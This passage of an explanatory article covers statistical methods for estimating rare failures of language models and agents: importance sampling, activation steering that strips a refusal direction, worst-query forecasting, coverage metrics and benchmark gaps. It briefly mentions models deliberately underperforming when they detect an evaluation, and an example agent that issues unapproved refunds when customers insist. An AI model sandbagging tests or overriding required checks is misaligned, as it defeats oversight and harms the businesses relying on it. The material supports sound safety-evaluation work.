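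More recent methods let the tester stop at any time for any reason. They rely on e-values, which *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) defines as nonnegative numbers that average at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. The tester multiplies them as results come in. If the hypothesis is true, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the tester can check it after every run. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends this to audits in which the tester also chooses the next cases based on earlier results.

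Bayesian stopping rules offer similar freedom, but *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that the test items must be in random order. If the easy items came first, stopping early would make the agent look better than it is.

### Ten thousand answers to the same question

So far p has been an assumed number. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often models that usually refuse a harmful request comply with it. They used 313 requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, such as one for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details, and added no jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards). They tested five small open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. For each request, they first took one answer with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and then sampled 10,000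 answers at temperature 1. Another language model judged which answers were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For many of the requests behind Llama-3.1-8B's 74% in the second column, the chance of a harmful answer is well below 1%, so the figure is not the rate at which the model complies. But a company that relied on the greedy answers would have concluded that the model refuses nearly everything and is about as safe as Qwen2.5-7B.

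At this scale, the judge's mistakes matter. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would make 63% of the requests look dangerous through these errors alone. The 17.9% figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that this judge errs less often, since an error rate of only 1 in 50,000 would account for all of it. The same rate couldn't explain Llama's 74.0% unless the judge makes many more mistakes on Llama's answers than on Olmo's. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible.

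### Importance sampling

The full experiment took 3.13 million answers per model, which is impractical as a routine test. Angell and colleagues therefore used importance sampling. They sampled from an altered model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model produces answer x, and q(x) the probability that the altered model, called the proposal, produces it. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. After drawing k answers from the proposal, they estimate the original model's rate of harmful answers as

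(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

On average this gives the right result, because an answer x appears with probability q(x) and is then weighted by p(x)/q(x), so the q(x) cancels. This holds only if the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 answers and the proposal gives it once in 10. A sample of 1,000 answers from the proposal contains the harmful answer about 100 times. Each occurrence is weighted by 0.001, the ratio of the two probabilities, so the estimate is 100 × 0.001/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. This estimate is typically off by around 10%. Sampling from the original model would take about 1.1 million answers to match that accuracy.

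That is the ideal case, where the proposal amplifies every harmful answer equally. Suppose instead that there are two harmful answers, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, and the proposal raises the first to 1 in 10 but lowers the second to 1 in a million. Nearly every sample of 1,000 will contain only the first. The estimate will then be about half the true rate, and the tester will not be able to detect the error from the sample. In about one sample in a thousand, the second answer will appear with a weight of 50, and the estimate will be about 500 times too high. The estimates are still correct on average, but a tester who uses the method once will almost certainly underestimate the risk.

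Angell and colleagues built a good proposal using activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it writes. They compared these signals on harmful and harmless requests, found a direction associated with refusing, and partly removed it. Removing more of it produces more harmful answers but makes them less like the original model's, so they also mixed the steered model with the original, or switched back to the original after the first few tokens. They chose the best combination by searching on 10% of the requests.

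With this proposal, the researchers needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The comparison is weakest for the rarest answers, because the reference values came from 10,000 ordinary samples, which contain one harmful answer on average when the probability is 1 in 10,000. The researchers also left out requests for which the reference value was zero. Some of their estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, are far too low to confirm by ordinary sampling.

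Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) have since estimated the probabilities of rarer events in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They object that steering requires examples of the failure, which can be as hard to find as the original problem is to solve. They instead train the proposal to make the event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, this was more than 800 times as efficient on average, even counting the training. But these events were appearances of a particular token in texts of up to 50 tokens, written by small models. The researchers chose them because they could calculate the true probabilities.

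Reichherzer and colleagues reverse the change that safety fine-tuning made to a model's token probabilities, continuing past the original model until the failure is common. They use about 1,000 labeled samples to estimate the failure rate at that point and how quickly it falls on the way back, then extrapolate to the fine-tuned model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, for failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000. The extrapolation avoided the large errors that ordinary reweighting sometimes produced when failures took several forms, as in the example with two harmful answers.

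### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Angell and colleagues estimate the risk of one request at a time, but a deployed model receives many different requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the risk of the worst ones. For each query in a test set, they measure the elicitation probability, the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behavior. A query with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is more worrying than one with a probability of 1 in a billion, even though both will probably get harmless answers in a test.

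The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the highest flood in a century. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p). For many distributions, the share S of queries that score above ψ follows

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

once ψ is high enough. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to rarer queries.

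This means that the exponent of the worst probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast is then 10⁻²·⁶⁷ for the worst query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1 in 60, for the worst in 100,000. A developer who had seen no elicitation probability above 1 in 10,000 would learn that a much more dangerous query was likely to arrive.

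Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether a small sample can forecast rare failures, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error was larger, about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Overall, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

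In most of these tests, "the behavior" was one fixed sentence containing the instructions, because calculating its probability takes only a single pass through the model, though a model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 full answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those with a telltale keyword. Their forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. They also tested multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, using 100,000 different system prompts. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice on a single question were again more accurate than the bell curve's.

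The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the ten highest scores already show the shape of the tail. In these tests of the worst query, the largest extrapolation was from 100 queries to 90,000. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for millions or billions of queries, but checking that would have been too expensive.

### From single replies to agent runs

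Neither Angell and colleagues nor Jones and colleagues tested agents that use tools. In principle, importance sampling extends easily to such agents. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns, but they did not test it. The formula multiplies the ratios p/q of all the model's replies, and a simulator plays the user.

Long runs are one obstacle. A run's weight is the product of one ratio per token, and Yang and colleagues point out that small discrepancies accumulate. Suppose the ratio typically deviates from 1 by 5% at each token, independently of the others. After 100 tokens, 1,000 weighted samples are worth about 780 ordinary ones. After 1,000 tokens, they are worth about 80. After 10,000 tokens, which is not unusual for an agent, even a billion weighted samples would be worth less than one ordinary sample, because a few enormous weights would dominate the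 total. A tester who knows which reply is critical can limit the damage by steering the model only for that reply and using the original model everywhere else, where the ratio is exactly 1.

Another difficulty in the refund example is that the agent already gives in 20% of the time once the check has timed out and the customer insists, so steering the model can raise that rate at most fivefold. Even a model steered to give in every time would issue an unchecked refund in only 1 in 2,000 conversations. The failure is rare mainly because a timeout and an insistent customer rarely occur together, and altering the model can't make the policy service time out.

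A method that doesn't alter the model may suit agents better. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many replies at once, pause them at intervals, and group the partial replies. They copy those that seem to be heading for the rare event and drop some of the others, adjusting the weights so that each group's total probability stays the same. The estimate is right on average with any grouping, but a poor one makes it noisier.

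Liu and colleagues present this method for single replies to a fixed prompt, but the same steps would work for the refund agent. Of 1,000 conversations, about ten will reach a timeout. The tester makes 50 copies of each, giving every copy 1/50 of the original weight. Among the 500 copies, about 25 customers insist and about five agents pay. Five failures weighted 1/50 each, out of 1,000 conversations, give an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000. This estimate has a typical error of around 55%, but 1,500 ordinary conversations would probably have shown no failures. The tester must be able to copy the whole state, including the order database and the simulated customer, and continue each copy independently.

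Worst-case forecasting is harder to apply to agents. A computer can calculate the probability of a single reply, but an agent's failure probability in a given scenario has to be estimated from repeated runs. The forecast also needs risks that increase gradually from one scenario to the next. In the refund example, the agent never breaks the rule in 99.95% of scenarios and breaks it 20% of the time in the rest. A test of 1,000 scenarios has a 61% chance of containing no dangerous one, in which case its ten highest failure probabilities would all be zero and there would be no trend to extend. Real customers probably vary more smoothly, from mildly impatient to furious, so the method might work for differences between users. It is less promising for tool results, since a policy check either times out or doesn't.

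Some evaluations of agents avoid long runs by starting partway through a task. To test whether an agent could complete a dangerous project, such as setting up its own infrastructure, testers divide the project into milestones and run the agent several times from a prepared state before each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what testers can conclude if every run fails. In its example, the agent fails ten runs at each of four milestones. The paper then calculates how many attempts the agent could make in deployment, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt, before its chance of finishing the project might exceed 1%. At 97.5% confidence, the limit is 169 attempts if every setback sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

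The difference arises because an agent that loses its progress when it fails has to pass all four milestones in a row. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing each one, its chance of finishing in 100 attempts is about 1 in 10 billion. An agent that saves its progress needs only four successes anywhere among the 100 attempts, so its chance is about 4 in a million.

Both results assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed in deployment than it was from the prepared states, whatever has happened earlier in the run. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test itself can't check this assumption. Suppose one deployment in 100 uses instructions with which every step succeeds, and every step fails in the rest. Each of two milestones then has a success rate of 1%, and multiplying these rates gives an estimate that the agent passes both in 1 deployment out of 10,000, when it actually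 does so in 1 out of 100.

### Do test scenarios represent deployment?

A sample supports conclusions only about the population it came from. Kaur gives the example of a model that fails on every request of one kind and no others, where that kind almost never occurs in the test but makes up nearly all real use. A test of any size can come back clean, even though the model will fail nearly every time in deployment. To rule this out, the tester needs an assumption or evidence that connects the test requests to those in deployment.

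For common safety benchmarks, that connection is weak. Kaur compared the wording of two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. In text similarity, prompts within the benchmarks scored 0.18 to 0.19 against each other but only about 0.06 against the real queries. This may not be a fault, because benchmarks of harmful prompts are supposed to resemble attacks and the real queries were mostly ordinary use. According to Kaur, there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with.

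Rewording a request can greatly change a model's chance of giving a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another language model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the worst paraphrase. In a check with ordinary sampling, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries for 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst paraphrases. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk of another. However, the researchers could reliably predict the worst risks among 70% of all the paraphrases from estimates for the other 30%. They split the paraphrases at random, which is the most favorable case for such a prediction.

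A small group of unusual users can account for most of the risk. *SCARCE* (2026), a method for estimating rare failures, models a chatbot's users as a large benign majority and a small adversarial share. If 1 in 1,000 of the refund agent's customers were fraudsters who succeeded 10% of the time, they would cause as many unchecked refunds as all the timeouts combined. A test that drew its customers from a list of polite complaints would include no fraudsters.

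The shop's own records are the best available source of realistic scenarios because they contain real customers and real timeouts in roughly the right proportions, but they describe only the past. If word spread that insisting gets the money faster, the share of customers who insist after a timeout might rise from 5% to 50%, and the failure rate would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 without any change to the agent. Jones and colleagues note the same limitation in their forecasts, because attackers adjust their queries to the model. The agent may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation, in which case a larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong behavior.

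## How is coverage measured when branches cannot be counted?

Testers of ordinary software can measure how much of a program they have tested because they have the code and can count its parts. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that the tests execute. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that they reach, so an "if" is fully covered only when the tests have made its condition both true and false. Path coverage is the share of complete routes through the program that they follow.

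Suppose the refund shop's harness makes three checks before it passes on a refund call. It adds a warning if the amount is over a limit, another if the order is more than a year old, and another if the customer has had a refund before. One test in which all three conditions hold executes every statement. A second test, in which none holds, covers the remaining branches. Path coverage takes eight tests, one for each combination of conditions. With twenty such checks, two tests would still cover every branch, but path coverage would take more than a million.

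A test that executes the whole program has full statement coverage even if it checks none of the results. Mutation testing measures whether the tests check the results. A tool makes small changes to the code, such as replacing "over the limit" with "under the limit", and runs the tests on each altered version, called a mutant. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original code but fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

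### Does higher coverage mean more faults found?

A good set of tests finds real faults, but usually nobody knows which faults a program contains, as Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) point out in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* Developers therefore use coverage as a substitute, and researchers disagree about how good a substitute it is.

The best-known critics of coverage, Inozemtseva and Holmes, compared 31,000 test suites (collections of tests) for five Java systems in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014). They judged each suite by how many mutants it killed. Suites with higher coverage killed more mutants but also contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and mutants killed was low to moderate. According to *Silent Success* (2026), a paper on misleading software checks,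 Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that developers should not use coverage as a quality target. A 2021 review of the study in *It Will Never Work in Theory* attributes most of coverage's predictive value to the number of tests.

*Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage for Measuring Test Suite Effectiveness?* (2015), a response by a researcher in mutation analysis, points out that the relation between coverage and effectiveness was strong before the correction for test suite size. The uncorrected relation matters in practice because a developer who finds an uncovered branch normally writes another test for it, so coverage and size grow together. A test also can't reveal a fault in a statement it never executes. Low coverage is therefore good evidence that a test suite has gaps, although high coverage is only weak evidence that it has none.

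Other studies are more favorable to coverage. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) compared the suites of many open-source projects, instead of many suites for one program, and found that statement coverage predicted the number of killed mutants better than branch or path coverage did. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarizes two more studies. Kochhar and colleagues found that coverage correlated moderately with test effectiveness in one large system and strongly in another. Chekam and colleagues found that fault detection improved markedly only once coverage was high.

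*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examines about 100,000 tests that eleven language models wrote for 318 Java methods with known bugs. The models wrote some tests from the faulty version of a method and some from the corrected one. When they worked from correct code, some coverage measures were useful for comparing how well different models' tests caught bugs, and the number of tests made little difference. When they worked from faulty code, coverage was unreliable. A model given faulty code may write a test that expects the wrong result, and that test then executes the faulty line and passes.

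*Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.11 between line coverage and mutation score. But most of the suites covered nearly 100% of the lines, so there was little variation in coverage to correlate with mutation score.

A testing goal counts as covered after one run that meets it, but the chance that the run exposes a particular fault depends on how closely the goal is tied to that fault. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) propose probabilistic coupling as a way to assess this. In the refund example, a conversation that reaches the branch for a timed-out policy check leads to an unchecked refund only 1% of the time. If the goal also requires an insistent customer, the chance is 20%.

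### How well do developers test the harness?

A harness is ordinary code, so all of these measures apply to it. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applies them to ten popular open-source agents, including OpenHands, Aider and OpenClaw. It concentrates on code that depends on the model's output, such as code that reads a reply, runs the requested tool or decides whether to block it. The paper's analysis tool finds this code by starting at each call to a language model and following the returned values through the harness. This code makes up, on average, 22% of an agent's lines and 32% of its branches.

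The developers' own tests covered an average of 41% of the branches in this code and killed 34% of its mutants. Kimi Code, a coding agent, had 83% branch coverage and a mutation score of 71%, while both figures were below 7% for RD-Agent, a research agent. Branch coverage for the projects as a whole was slightly lower, at 37%, so developers don't seem to neglect this code in particular. About 38% of the mutants were in code that no test executed. Tests executed roughly another 26% without detecting them, which coverage alone would not have revealed.

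Xiong and colleagues also examined a sample of 700 conditions that decide which branch the harness takes. The tests had produced every outcome for 26%, some outcomes for 25%, and none for 50%. Tests fully covered 38% of the conditions that handle tool calls, but only 18% of those that handle recovery from errors. For the refund agent, error recovery would include responding to a timed-out policy check. The researchers suggest that tool calls are easier to test because they follow a fixed format, whereas a test of error recovery must reconstruct a plausible history of the run. Kimi Code's developers had written reusable stand-ins for the model and its tools, which makes such histories easier to set up.

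The researchers then built HarnessTester, in which a language model writes tests for code that the existing tests miss. The model receives guidance on how the parts of a harness interact and can look up definitions in the code so that its fake replies and tool results have the right form. In two hours per project, HarnessTester raised branch coverage of the model-dependent code by 25 percentage points on average. On recent versions of the agents, its tests revealed 122 bugs, of which 88 were previously unknown, and developers have confirmed 69. One was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. Its harness is supposed to remove passwords and other secrets before saving the run's history, but it left secrets inside nested lists readable.

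These results show that poorly tested code contained real faults, but finding such faults is still hard. In another experiment, Xiong and colleagues used 250 bugs that developers had already fixed, and told HarnessTester which function or class contained each one. It found 43 of them, while the best existing test generators found two.

HarnessTester's tests give the harness scripted replies, so they show what the harness does with a reply but not how likely the model is to write it. Code coverage also can't reveal missing code. If the refund agent's developer never wrote a check for an approval, the harness could have 100% branch coverage and still carry out every unapproved refund the model requests.

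### AgentAssay's five scores

Huo and colleagues note that code coverage leaves out much of what matters for an agent, including its choice of tools, its memory and its effects on the environment. AgentAssay, the testing framework by Bhardwaj, has five coverage scores intended to fill this gap:

- **Tool coverage** is the number of tools used in at least one run, divided by the number of tools available.
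- **Path coverage** is the number of different decision paths observed, divided by an estimate of how many exist.
- **State coverage** is 1 − e^(−s/λ), where s is the number of different abstract states observed and λ is a constant.
- **Boundary coverage** is the share of parameter boundaries that the runs have tested, such as a refund of one cent or of the full price.
- **Model coverage** is the number of language models tested, divided by the number the agent is meant to support.

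The overall score is the geometric mean, (C₁C₂C₃C₄C₅)^(1/5), so it is zero if any of the five is zero. Developers can set a minimum score and require a person to review any agent below it before release.

The refund agent reaches 100% tool coverage in a single uneventful conversation, because it uses all four tools. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this score does not measure how the agent uses them.

A decision path is the sequence of actions and tools in a run, without the results, so a tester could see every decision path and still miss a violation of the refund rule. Suppose the agent looks up the order, requests the policy check, writes to the customer, issues the refund and sends an email. The agent follows this path in a correct run, when it tells the customer that the refund was approved. It also follows this path when it reports a timeout, the customer insists, and it issues the refund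 anyway.

State coverage depends on λ, which Bhardwaj defines as the number of different abstract states to expect for this kind of agent. If the tester has observed 50 states, state coverage is 92% with λ = 20, 63% with λ = 50, and 22% with λ = 200. With perfect scores on everything else, the overall score would be 98% with λ = 20 and 74% with λ = 200. If the minimum for release were 80%, the choice of λ would determine whether the agent needed a review. Even if the agent has exactly 50 states, the runs reach all of them, and the tester sets λ to 50, state coverage is still 63%. Bhardwaj recommends estimating λ from initial test runs, but admits that this is a "chicken-and-egg problem". State coverage also depends on how the tester groups detailed states into abstract ones.

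Bhardwaj proposes that test suites with higher coverage scores find more faults. The experiments don't test this because they don't compare coverage with faults found. They measure token use, cost, response times and how well different methods detect changes in behavior.

AgentAssay also has a mutation score, based on mutants of the agent with an altered prompt, tool list, model or context. For example, a tester could delete the instruction to check the policy before paying. Since an agent's results vary anyway, a mutant counts as killed only if the tests reach a different verdict or detect a statistically significant change. If the deletion causes unchecked refunds in half of all conversations, a few dozen runs will reveal it. If it raises the rate of unchecked refunds from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a test of 1,000 conversations will probably detect nothing. The tester may then presume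 the mutant is equivalent to the original agent and leave it out of the score. Bhardwaj notes that such mistakes inflate the mutation score.

### Estimating the number of unseen paths

For an open-ended agent, nobody knows how many decision paths there are. Bhardwaj estimates the number with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area. If a sample contains many species that appear only once, there are probably others that it missed. Let d be the number of different paths observed, f₁ the number that occurred exactly once, and f₂ the number that occurred exactly twice. The Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, is

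d + f₁²/(2f₂).

Suppose 20 test conversations with the refund agent follow eight different paths. One path occurs seven times, one occurs five times, two occur twice each, and four occur once each. The estimated total is 8 + 4²/(2 × 2) = 12 paths, so path coverage is 8/12, or 67%.

This score can fall when testing finds a new path. If the next conversation repeats one of the four paths seen once, f₁ drops to 3 and f₂ rises to 3, so the estimated total becomes 9.5 and coverage rises to 84%. If the conversation instead follows a new path, the estimated total increases to 15.25 and coverage drops to 59%. Bhardwaj expects these drops to become negligible as more paths accumulate.

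A more serious limitation is that Chao1 estimates a lower bound on the number of paths. To see why, let xᵢ be the number of times path i occurs on average in a test of this size. For a rare path, the chance of not occurring at all is about e^(−xᵢ), the chance of occurring once is xᵢe^(−xᵢ), and the chance of occurring twice is xᵢ²e^(−xᵢ)/2. Adding these up over all paths gives F₀, F₁ and F₂, the expected numbers of paths that occur never, once and twice. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, F₁² ≤ 2F₀F₂, and therefore

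F₀ ≥ F₁²/(2F₂).

The two sides are equal only if all paths are equally likely. (The estimate from a single test can still be too high by chance.)

An agent's paths are usually far from equally likely. Suppose ten common paths account for 99% of conversations, and 1,000 rare paths, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, account for the rest. A test of 1,000 conversations will contain all the common paths and about ten of the rare ones, most likely once each. Since no path has occurred exactly twice, the formula would divide by zero. A standard correction replaces the added term with f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)), which is 45 here. The estimated total is then 65 paths instead of the true 1,010, so estimated path coverage is 31% when the test has covered only 2% of the paths.

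If the harness defines the possible orders of steps in an explicit graph, Bhardwaj suggests counting all the paths through it up to a maximum length, which gives an upper bound instead. If an agent can make one to five calls to four tools in any order, there are 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,364 possible sequences. The eight paths in the small test would then be 0.6% coverage rather than 67%. But many of those sequences, such as five emails in a row, may never occur.

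### How likely is the next run to be new?

For someone deciding whether to deploy an agent, the number of unseen paths matters less than how often the agent will take them. The Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to the codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good, addresses this directly. After n runs, the probability that the next run follows a new path is approximately

f₁/n.

For the test of 20 conversations, this estimate is 4/20, or 20%. For the test of 1,000 conversations with ten one-off paths, it is 1%, close to the true figure of 0.99%. The data are enough to estimate the combined probability of the unseen paths accurately, even though Chao1 missed more than 900 of them.

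If a tester adds one more run and shuffles all n + 1, the last run takes a new path exactly when that path occurs only once among them. Every run is equally likely to come last, so the chance of a new path is the expected number of paths that occur once among the n + 1 runs, divided by n + 1. The tester has only n runs, so they use f₁/n as an approximation, where f₁ is the number of paths that occur once in those n runs.

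The unexplored probability is the total probability of runs that leave the examined part of the tool-use tree. If the examined part consists of the paths already seen, Good–Turing estimates this probability. The estimate doesn't require a grader, only a record of which runs followed the same path. If the agent breaks its rule only on paths the tester hasn't seen, the failure rate can't be higher than the unexplored probability. This bound doesn't help if a failure follows the same path as a success, as in the refund example.

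The result also depends on what counts as the same path. In Yagubyan's repeated runs, the agents often repeated a sequence of tools but rarely the exact wording of a message. If paths included the wording, nearly every run would be new and the estimate would be close to 100%, much higher than if paths included only the tool sequence. Like any sampled figure, the estimate applies only to the conditions of the test.

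### Looking for gaps in safety benchmarks

Researchers can try to construct the cases a test has missed rather than estimate them. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a system called SafeAudit to do this for three agent safety benchmarks.

SafeAudit gives a language model the list of tools in an environment, such as email or online shopping. The model enumerates sequences of tool calls that a real user might trigger and looks for a step in each that could go wrong. It then turns these patterns into concrete test cases with different users and circumstances. In one example, a user asks the agent to forward financial results to the head of billing. The contact search returns an employee and an outside contractor, and the agent sends the confidential file to whichever is listed first.

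To check whether the benchmark already covers such a case, SafeAudit converts the benchmark into rules. For each benchmark case, a language model writes a rule, beginning with "MUST" or "MUST NOT", that should prevent the unsafe behavior. An algorithm then selects a small set of rules that together make the agent safe on all the benchmark's cases, and a person removes duplicates, leaving 7 to 20 rules per environment. Chen and colleagues add these rules to the agent's instructions one after another and rerun the generated cases, dropping each case once the agent handles it safely. Cases still unsafe at the end count as uncovered, and the uncovered rate is their share of all generated cases.

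The main experiment used four environments from each benchmark, 500 generated cases per environment, and agents based on three inexpensive models from 2024. The table shows the range of uncovered rates across the four environments.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 52–70% | 52–63% | 11–28% |
| AgentHarm | 13–19% | 6–10% | 12–20% |
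| ToolSafety | 42–78% | 6–30% | 10–35% |

Chen and colleagues summarize this by saying that more than 20% of unsafe patterns were left uncovered. The average of all 36 results is 31%, but every result for AgentHarm is below 20%. In a smaller experiment with GPT-5 on five environments from Agent-SafetyBench, the rates were between 7% and 13%.

### What is the uncovered rate a share of?

The uncovered rate is a share of the cases that SafeAudit generated, so a rate of 56% does not mean that the benchmark misses 56% of the ways an agent can be unsafe. SafeAudit prompts its generator to maximize "rule resistance" and to discard patterns that simple rules would block, so a high rate partly reflects how well the generator follows those instructions. With GPT-4o-mini in the email environment, 282 of the 500 cases (56%) remained uncovered. If the generator had also written 500 easy cases that the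 rules blocked, the rate would have fallen to 28% without any change in the benchmark's gaps.

Chen and colleagues' comparison with other generators confirms that the uncovered rate depends on how the new cases are written as well as on how complete the benchmark is. For the same email environment and agent, the rate was 32% when a language model wrote unsafe scenarios directly and 40% with an earlier method called SIRAJ.

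The rate also depends on the agent. If an agent ignores a rule that addresses a case, the case counts as uncovered even though the benchmark contains the relevant lesson. The rates for Llama 3.1 8B might be low because it sometimes avoided harm by failing to do anything. It completed only 56% to 72% of harmless tasks, depending on the environment.

Chance could lower the rate, because each rule gives a case another run and one safe run is enough to remove it. If none of the rules helps with a particular case and the agent acts unsafely in 80% of runs, the case has a 7% chance (0.8¹²) of remaining after all 12 rules for the email environment.

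A language model judges whether each run is safe, with a reported accuracy of 91.5%. When Chen and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the rate for email fell from 56% to 46%, while the rate for a banking environment rose from 38% to 44%. SafeAudit found more uncovered cases than the comparison method with either judge, so the ranking of the two methods seems more reliable than the percentages. The GPT-5 rates, between 7% and 13%, are especially uncertain. If the judge consistently misread 8.5% of safe cases as unsafe, that error could account for much of them.

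The researchers also measured how the rate changed as they increased the number of generated cases from 10 to 100. It rose and then leveled off, which they interpret as progress towards broader coverage. But the rate is a proportion, so it can level off while the number of new problems keeps growing. If half of all new cases are uncovered, the rate stays at 50% however many cases the generator produces. Testing whether the generator is running out of new kinds of failure to reveal would require counting how many cases reveal a kind that earlier cases did not.

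Chen and colleagues classify failures by five mechanisms, such as ambiguous or outdated information, and four positions, such as retrieving data or carrying out an action. Counting how many of the 20 combinations a benchmark includes could help a developer measure its coverage. The classification also labels the detail that separates the right action from the wrong one, such as a person's role or a date, but those labels are open-ended. In most environments, more than half of the uncovered cases were new according to this classification. A developer can inspect and fix each of these problems, regardless of how they interpret the overall rate.

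### Which scores have a real denominator?

| Score | Denominator | Meaning of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Statement or branch coverage | All statements or branches in the code | The tests executed everything the developers wrote |
| Tool, boundary or model coverage | A list the developer can write down | The tests included every item at least once |
| Mutation score | The mutants made, without those presumed equivalent | The tests killed all the remaining mutants |
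| Path coverage with Chao1 | An estimate that is usually too low | No path has occurred exactly once |
| State coverage | None | The score never reaches 100% |
| SafeAudit's uncovered rate | The cases the generator wrote | The rules blocked none of them |

Code, tools, parameter boundaries and supported models can be counted, so a developer can see exactly which ones are untested and write tests for them. The mutation score's denominator can also be counted, but it depends on which changes the mutation tool makes.

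Path and state coverage mainly track novelty, so they help a tester decide whether further runs still reveal anything new. But a path coverage of 67% doesn't mean the tester has examined two thirds of the tree. The Good–Turing estimate also relies on novelty, but it divides by the number of runs, which the tester knows. That makes it a better basis for estimating risk, as long as the test conditions resemble real use.

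Even when the items to be covered can be counted, the developer may count the wrong set. *Silent Success* describes nine cases in which people or software treated evidence for a weak claim as support for a stronger one. In seven of them, a single query, command or comparison would have exposed the mistake. Suppose the refund shop's test setup lists four tools, but the deployed agent has a fifth that issues store credit. Tool coverage can then be 100% without any test of store credit, and the developer could notice this just by comparing the two lists.

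## When can different states be treated as one?

AgentAssay's state score and any exhaustive search of an agent's decisions both depend on how a tester groups detailed states into abstract ones. A model checker saves work by examining each state only once, even if many paths lead to it. This helps only when different paths reach the same state, which rarely happens with an agent.

Suppose the policy check times out in two conversations. One customer writes "fine, I'll wait" and the other writes "OK, no rush". The harness adds each message to the prompt, and every later reply depends on the whole prompt, so the two conversations are in different states from then on. A single run also can't return to an earlier state, because its prompt keeps growing (unless the harness shortens or summarizes the history). The graph of states therefore becomes a tree, with exactly one path to each state. The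 earlier process with twenty two-way choices had 61 states because its branches rejoined. It would have 4,194,301 if each state also included a record of all past choices.

Recorded runs show the same growth. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) arranged runs from twelve public datasets into prefix trees, in which every different beginning of a run is a separate state. They recorded only the type of each step, such as "search" or "edit", not its wording. Even so, a standard method for merging states still had 59,510 states when it reached its two-minute limit on a coding agent's runs. The researchers' own method reduced the same runs to 25 states by treating many histories as equivalent.

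### Abstraction maps

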